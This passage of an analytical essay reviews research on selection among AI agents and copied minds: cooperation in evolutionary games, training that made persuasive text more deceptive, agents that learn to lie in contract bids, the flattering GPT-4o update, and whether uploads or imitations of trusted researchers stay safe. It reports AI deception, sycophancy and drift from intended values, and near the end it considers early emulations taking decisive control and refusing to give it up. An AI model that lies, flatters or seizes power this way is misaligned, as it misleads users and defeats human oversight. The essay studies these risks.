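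Starting conditions may also have mattered. In the three successful runs with Claude, first-generation agents gave 50% or more on average, but in the two failures they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society needs a certain amount of cooperation at the start. But with only five runs, the three most generous would be the three successful ones one time in ten even if early generosity made no difference.

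Selection may not explain all of the difference between models. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may tend to shift strategies in that direction when it rewrites them, and Vallinder and Hughes did not run a version without selection for comparison. But in the best Claude run, the more generous agents survived in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run.

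Vallinder and Hughes then let donors punish a recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did better with this option, although they used it only about once in 1,700 encounters. They could already withhold gifts from stingy agents, and the threat of punishment may have been enough. Gemini agents punished in one encounter in seven and became much poorer. GPT-4o agents rarely punished, and their results changed little.

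When donors could see only the recipient's last gift, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and Gemini's temporary gains disappeared. Donors who can't see whom a recipient refused can't tell a miser from someone who refused to help a cheat.

### Pairs and crowds

Two studies of newer models seem to disagree. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) found that cooperation usually survives. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that it mostly collapses in large groups.

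Zúñiga Bolívar used three styles of prompt to ask four models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. He then set up populations of twelve agents, four of each kind. Agents that scored higher were more likely to be copied in place of others, and each run continued until only one kind was left. He did 500 runs for each of the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

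If attitude made no difference, each kind would win a third of the runs. Aggressive agents won only 2–27%. Cooperative agents won most often in ten of the twelve combinations, and neutral agents, who usually cooperate too, won most often in the other two. Long matches explain much of this. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt, aggressive agents averaged only 1.89 points a round against cooperative ones, because the cooperative agents soon retaliated. Two cooperative agents playing each other averaged 2.98 points each.

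Two changes helped the aggressive agents. When Zúñiga Bolívar reversed 10% of moves at random, they won more often in all twelve combinations. Many cooperative strategies answer a defection with a defection, so one accidental defection can set off repeated retaliation between two cooperative players. The aggressive agents also did better when the model criticised and improved its own strategies before playing. Claude's improved aggressive agents averaged 2.82 points against cooperative ones, nearly keeping pace with them, and won 23% of runs instead of 2%. This resembles the evidence on psychopathy at work, where hot-headed people do badly but calculating ones do less badly.

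In some runs, eight of the twelve agents (67%) were aggressive from the start. With random errors as well, aggressive agents won between 52% and 77% of these runs, exceeding their starting share of 67% in only two combinations. These conditions removed most of cooperation's advantage but generally didn't give aggression one.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Every user chose one of three models and told it to look after either the group or the user alone. The model then wrote a strategy and turned it into a program. The assistants played in groups. In the public goods game, players could keep a unit or contribute it to a fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. In the collective risk game, everyone gained if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, players harvested a resource that could recover only if enough of them limited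 their harvest.

After each set of games, every user looked at one other user chosen at random and sometimes switched to that user's model and instruction. A switch was more likely the more the other user had earned by comparison. Selection was weak, since a user switched half the time when earnings were equal and only 73% of the time when the other user was ahead by the largest possible amount. But selection continued for 2,000 generations, and the researchers ran each version 100 times.

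| Game | Assistants told to serve the group, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Assistants told to serve the group, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

A welfare score of 0% means the group earned the lowest total it could, and 100% means it earned the highest. In groups of 64, selfish assistants took over in all three games, and most of the possible gains disappeared.

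Group size matters in the public goods game. A player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, and so loses nearly the whole unit. Small groups also vary more. If half of all users want to serve the group, one in sixteen random groups of four has no selfish players, while a group of 64 without any would practically never form. The small groups without selfish players do very well, and other users copy them.

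The disagreement between the two studies probably has to do with retaliation. In Zúñiga Bolívar's matches, each agent played a single opponent for a long time and could retaliate if betrayed. In the games that Willis and colleagues used, players saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, not which ones, so a player who stopped cooperating in protest also hurt those who had cooperated. But the studies also used different games, populations and rules for copying, and Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open which difference matters.

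Hanson's clans would fall between these two cases. Customers could retaliate against a clan whose member cheated them, but not if they couldn't trace the harm to any clan. The large groups are the better guide to untraceable harm.

Neither study supports describing a model as cooperative or selfish in general. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of Zúñiga Bolívar's four models, and in one combination its cooperative agents won 70% of runs. But in the large groups, its selfish version made up 65% of the final population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. New versions of a model can also behave differently from old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost exactly as well in Zúñiga Bolívar's basic test as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in an earlier study, but *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini defects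 33 times as often as GPT-4o Mini. A company that replaced one with the other in its purchasing department could get a very different negotiator, despite the similar names.

### Training one model on what wins

The agents in these games didn't have to persuade anyone. Two studies have examined persuasion, which gives agents a reason to lie. One retrained models on the texts that won, and the other let agents rewrite their own instructions without changing the models, so neither study copied successful agents.

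*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) takes its name from Alexander's essay on competition that nobody controls. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about real news. For each product, politician or story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They instructed the models to stick to the truth.

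The trained models won slightly more often. The largest gain was in social media posts, where the trained Qwen beat the untrained model about 57.5% of the time. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the texts for harmful content. The table shows its results for the second method.

| Share of texts containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
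| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates went up. One invented detail was that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Most of the increases are small, but they look larger in the paper's summary because it gives relative changes. The "188.6%" rise in disinformation is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misleading claims by 5.7%.

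It is also unclear how much the lies helped. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won only half a percentage point more often. The training may have picked up false claims that happened to appear in winning pitches, just as copying a lawyer's mind for her skill would also copy her vanity. Still, the training does seem to have made pitches more persuasive. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases.

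In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract, each with private information about what it could really deliver. A client (GPT-4o) chose between them based on what they said. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers tried this with six models and 50 contracts.

When the instructions said nothing about deception, the agents made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions before any revision and in 90–98% afterwards. The share of their turns that contained a false claim rose for every model. They also won far more often, with GPT-5's share of contracts won rising from 6% to 48%.

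Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that honest newcomers could not displace once everybody used it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it had no population and allowed only one revision. It is also weak evidence about how much honesty disadvantages an agent. When some agents were encouraged to become more truthful, Gemini won every contract but still made more than five false claims per session. The experiment does show how quickly lying can increase when the client cannot check a claim, never sees the finished work and doesn't remember who lied last time, though human firms might be no more honest under those conditions.

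Training on success has a wider reach than copying. If an owner copies a persuasive liar, the existing honest agents stay honest until they are replaced, and some may survive in a small part of the market. Training can change a model for millions of users at once, though its developer can undo the change just as quickly by restoring an earlier version, as happened in 2025.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

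On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

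User approval affected this version both in training and in the decision to release it. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that the model is trained to increase. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said that a thumbs-down usually does mean something went wrong, but that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. It concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

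OpenAI then compared the new version with the old one in trials on users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the new model seemed slightly "off". Nobody had told them to look for flattery. Users in the trials rated it well, which persuaded OpenAI to release it. This second step was selection in the sense used here, since a version that pleased a sample of users replaced its predecessor for almost everyone.

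Users often rate an answer before they see where its advice leads, which helps explain the result. If someone asks ChatGPT about a plan to leave a steady job and sell candles, praise may earn a thumbs-up within a minute. The plan may take a year to fail, and by then nobody goes back to change the rating. Grijalva and colleagues described something similar with narcissists, who make their best impression at a first meeting. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all because he doubted that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong.

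OpenAI promised to change its training methods and instructions to steer the model away from flattery, and to add safeguards for honesty. It could correct the mistake quickly because it controlled every copy and had kept the earlier version. Users had also noticed at once because the flattery was blatant. A slightly flattering version might have passed the same trials and stayed in use. In an economy with many competing owners, one might have kept the flattering version because customers preferred it.

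Users' preferences continued to affect which models OpenAI ran. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected to losing a model they had become fond of, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

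## Copies of people chosen because they are trusted

OpenAI released a flattering model because users liked it. Some people who worry about advanced AI would rather choose which minds to copy by their character. They would find a few careful, decent people, copy or imitate them many times, and give the copies the work where mistakes would be most dangerous, especially making more powerful machines safe.

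*How safe are uploads*, a LessWrong discussion post, argues that if human society has some hope of designing a safe AI, a community of uploads has at least as good a chance, and that anyone who can find properly motivated people can get properly motivated uploads by copying them. Uploads might also be less likely to build something dangerous by accident. Faster computers let researchers produce things by trial and error that they do not understand, but an upload speeds up with the computer it runs on, so from its point of view computers never get faster.

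Anna Salamon made a similar case in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman. She did not expect a world of emulations to last, since emulated researchers could design AI faster than human ones, but she thought passing through that stage would probably make the world safer. Emulations might take a longer view because they could live indefinitely. They might also take the risks of the next huge technological change more seriously, having already lived through one.

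Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) relied on the judgement of a single imagined person. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains it, a mathematical model of one human brain spends centuries in a specified environment reflecting on what is good, and the AI's goal is whatever that brain finally settles on. The AI only has to estimate the result, much as a mathematician can define the number of primes below an enormous number without counting them. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that did not obviously lead to something terrible, but he did not think it was an adequate way to control AI. In later proposals he replaced the centuries of reflection with many short consultations, in which an imitation of a person answers a question by putting smaller questions to other imitations of the same person, which do the same in turn.

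In both schemes everything depends on one person, and no copy competes with another. Selection can begin once there are two people and somebody has to decide how much computing power each gets.

### Two careful researchers

Suppose a laboratory picks two honest researchers, Nora and Felix, to check whether new AI systems are safe to release. Nora runs every test twice. Felix repeats a test only if the first result looks odd, so he finishes 110 reports in the time Nora takes to finish 100. The laboratory makes perfect copies of both and gives each clan of copies half of its computers. Every month it divides the computers again in proportion to the number of reports each clan finished, so the ratio of Felix's share to Nora's grows by a factor of 1.1 each month.

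After a year Felix's clan has 76% of the computers, and after two years (24 rounds) about 91%. No copy has changed, and nobody at the laboratory decided that second tests were unnecessary.

If Nora misses a serious flaw in 1% of systems and Felix in 3%, the laboratory's overall rate of missed flaws rises from about 2% to 2.8%. Felix is as honest as Nora but less careful. He looks like the better worker in the monthly figures, but the people a flawed system would harm should prefer Nora.

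But the rate can never go above Felix's own rate of 3%. As long as the copies are perfect and do not change, selection can't make the population worse than its worst original. This is an advantage of starting with good people, but it disappears once copies can differ from their originals.

### Faulty copies and changed copies

Copying errors and divergence would each leave the laboratory with even fewer careful copies. Selection alone leaves Nora's clan with 9.2% of the computers after two years. Her careful copies have only 8.8% if a copying error made one copy in twenty careless from the start, and 6.9% if 1% of the careful ones also lose the habit each month. Resets would deal with the loss from divergence, and better copying with the loss from errors, but neither would bring back the share that Nora lost to Felix through selection.

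These calculations assume that the faults do not affect output. A fault that raised output would spread and could make a copy worse than either original.

A commenter on *How safe are uploads* pointed out that a tumour or a random change in brain chemistry can make a sane, trustworthy person dangerously insane, and that uploading is a bigger change than either. Others replied that a damaged upload would not become superintelligent by itself, so researchers would have time to repair it, with much better tools than drugs. They added that running on a computer would not in itself enable an upload to edit itself. These replies are reassuring about madness, which people would notice, but less so about subtler changes, such as a copy of Nora skipping one in every ten of her second tests.

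*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a more recent LessWrong post, proposes that people get AI they can trust by creating emulations of themselves. It predicts that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and that some people's emulations would serve them almost perfectly. But an emulation would have to keep studying its original to keep understanding her goals, and the post suggests that near-perfect loyalty would probably decay into the weaker kind eventually.

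One commenter doubted that he still had the values he held ten years ago. The author replied that we usually endorse the way our values change. The commenter thought this was mostly because we already hold the new values when we endorse them. His point is the one that matters for Nora's employers, because they chose her for the values she had when they copied her. Her later copies might become less strict and sincerely approve of the change.

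### How closely a system can imitate one person

Trained imitations will probably be available long before emulations. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not wipe us out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human.

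Cohen and Hutter also reply to six arguments for the opposite view. One is that a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, and the part that decides could seize the world's resources in order to predict better. They answer that this part would never have seen its choices affect anything outside the computation. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that they have no outside effects, so it would have no reason to look for any.

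The main argument is fairly convincing about extinction but covers little else. An imitation could enslave people, or carelessly approve a dangerous system, and still behave much as some humans would. The historical record is also limited, because nobody in it could make a million copies of himself. We don't know what most people would do with that much power, so we don't know what a faithful imitation would do.

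Rewarding an imitation for its output can also make it act less like the person it imitates. Developers often train a language model to earn rewards while penalising it for straying too far from a second model that only predicts text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, showed that this penalty can fail even if the second model predicts what a trusted person would do. In a situation unlike any the person has faced, a cautious predictor can rule out few actions, so the system may pursue reward in ways the person never would and incur little penalty. If the laboratory rewarded an imitation of Nora for finishing reports, the imitation might start to act unlike her even though its developers penalised it for straying from her predicted behaviour.

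*Alignment as uploading with more steps* also casts doubt on the idea that imitation with very large neural networks is safe by default. One worry, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that predicting a person is harder than being that person, so a good enough predictor might be more like a clever actress playing the part, with thoughts of her own. The paper suggests making prediction easier by giving the system recordings of the person's brain activity. Very recent recordings would let the system read off the person's decisions, so the trainers would gradually supply older ones. They would also start with an untrained network, because a large existing model might already be cleverer than the person.

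Current imitations are much cruder. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave the transcripts to a language model and had it answer questions as each person would. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the imitations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. They were less accurate at predicting behaviour in economic games, such as how much money someone would share with a stranger.

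*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported worse results from a harder test, which compared people with their imitations in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and the imitations varied less than the people did. Detailed personal data helped predict how people ranked relative to one another but hardly improved predictions of their exact answers. The imitations were more accurate for people who were better educated, richer or politically moderate.

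Imitation therefore removes much of the difference between people, which was the reason for choosing particular people. Suppose the correlation for carefulness were also 0.2. Someone more careful than 98% of people would get an imitation more careful than only about two-thirds of the other imitations. Imitations of Nora and Felix might both behave the way the language model typically portrays a careful researcher. Selection would then have less variation to act on, but only because Nora's imitation had already lost her unusual care.

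Both studies used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may do better. A commenter on the LessWrong post imitates people by giving a language model a very long prompt, and calls the results surprisingly good. But matching someone's survey answers is weak evidence about whether an imitation would repeat a tedious test when nobody was checking.

### Fixed shares

The most direct safeguard is to limit how many copies each person may have. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such limits need not discriminate against digital minds. They write that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would probably restrict human reproduction too. They mention quotas, and bonds that parents would post to cover their offspring's needs. A person and all their copies might also have to share one vote, so that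 nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

A quota that gives Nora's and Felix's clans half the computing power each stops selection between them completely. It has to limit computing power, not just the number of copies, because one copy running at ten times the normal speed can do the work of ten. A bond would not stop selection if the clans paid it out of their earnings, because Felix's clan would earn more and could post more bonds. If each clan shared one vote, Felix's clan would have only one of the two votes even when it had 91% of the computers. This would protect Nora's say in how the laboratory is run, but Felix's copies would still write most of the reports.

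Under the quota in this example, with equal shares, the laboratory produces less than 4% fewer reports than it would after two years of rewarding output.

A lottery would be a worse way to separate computing power from output than fixed shares, because it can eliminate a clan by chance. Suppose the laboratory has 20 machines and each month fills every one with a copy of a randomly chosen current worker. One clan will disappear after a little over two years on average, and it is as likely to be Nora's as Felix's.

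Quotas do not prevent selection among copies of the same person. Suppose 100 copies of Nora have diverged slightly, and each month the laboratory uses the most productive one as the template for the rest. The best of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If skipping tests correlates at 0.3 with output among these copies, the new template will be about 0.75 standard deviations more inclined to skip them than the average copy was. The laboratory could repeat this every month without exceeding Nora's quota. Going back to the original saved state each time would prevent this drift, but would throw away whatever the copies had learned.

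### Audits and mutual checks

Audits can turn selection in Nora's favour. In the example, Nora misses one flaw in every 100 reports and Felix misses 3.3 in every 110. If auditors found every missed flaw and the laboratory deducted five reports for each, Nora would score 95 and Felix 93.5, and her clan would grow. If auditors found only a tenth of the missed flaws, the laboratory would have to deduct 50 reports for each flaw found to give the same average scores.

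But auditors can only penalise flaws they find, so if a flaw stays hidden until millions of people are using a system, Felix keeps his advantage until then. The choice of auditors also matters. If the laboratory chose them at random from its copies after two years, about 91% would be copies of Felix, who see nothing wrong with running a test once.

Another safeguard is to copy many people who can check one another. *3. Uploading*, a post in a series on AI and ethics, argues that uploads would not be aligned with humans or with each other, because humans are not aligned with each other. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people, and feared a perfect copy of someone like that. The author answered that the plan is to copy more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned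 out to be evil, the author said, the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

Mutual checks work only while the others are strong enough. Suppose ten people start with equal shares and one of them has Felix's 10% advantage. After 24 rounds, that person's clan has 52% of the computing power. With a hundred people, reaching half takes 49 rounds, only about twice as long. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who cuts corners. Mutual checks therefore need fixed shares to keep any one clan from outgrowing the rest.

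Each clan also has to be able to see what the others are doing. Another commenter feared that people would secretly run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them. If somebody was forcing an honest person's copies to work against their original, the same secrecy would hide it.

Carefully screening the first people to be copied could reduce the risk, but it introduces its own bias. The post suggests choosing the first few groups for philosophical competence. A commenter replied that this would select far too many atheists, and that many people would oppose giving so much power to a group that did not share their views.

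### If rivals do not hold back

A laboratory with fixed shares still has to compete with others. Suppose it averages 105 reports a month for each unit of computing power, while a rival that copies only people like Felix averages 110. If both turn their output into more computers at the same rate, the ratio of the rival's computers to the laboratory's grows by a factor of about 1.048 a month. If they start with the same number of computers, the rival has about 75% of their combined computers after two years.

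The real gap could be much larger. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that imitation will cost considerably more than ordinary ways of building AI. A commenter imagined one company that used only emulated humans and another that built new minds with a working memory of a million items, compared with about seven for humans. Shulman saw a related danger among emulations. If falling behind meant not being able to afford hardware, owners might have to accept changes that raised output at some risk of insanity or altered values.

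One reply is that the careful side might start ahead. In the example, if the careful laboratory begins with four times as many computers as its rival, the rival needs about 30 months to catch up. Salamon thought emulation could give the leader much more subjective time than that. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest competitor in building the atomic bomb. A group with a similar lead whose emulations ran a thousand times as fast as humans would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

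Such speeds would need an enormous amount of hardware. By the estimate given earlier, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations in real time, so they could run only about two at a thousand times that speed, even if adding chips could always make an emulation faster. The emulations would also have more time to change. If the group restarted each copy after a subjective year, copies would have to hand over their work thousands of times. Otherwise, the group would be trusting minds thousands of years older than any it had tested.

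Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation arrive first. Emulation needs faster hardware, better brain imaging and more knowledge of how brains compute, all of which could also help people build brain-like AI without copying anyone.

The other reply is an agreement to limit copying. A commenter on *How safe are uploads* doubted that governments would reach one in time, because decision-makers around the world would have to be convinced of the danger quickly, perhaps during an arms race over uploads. Shulman's joint inspection teams could help enforce an agreement, since he thought they could police the copying of emulations, and experiments on them, as well as weapons. They could do this only if every country let them in.

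If no agreement is possible, a leader might use its advantage to stop everyone else. Shulman noted that a power far enough ahead could disarm its rivals. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that regulators might ban reckless competitors, or that a small team of early emulations might take a decisive step to block them. The author thinks the emulations can work out the details. But a team able to block every rival could also refuse to give up power. A commenter asked why the first people copied would go on to copy anyone else once in control. The author replied that, if chosen, they would probably try to copy many others in the second group and would not become a singleton. The reply may well be sincere, but staged tests like Shulman's could hardly confirm it, because a chance at that much power is so hard to fake.
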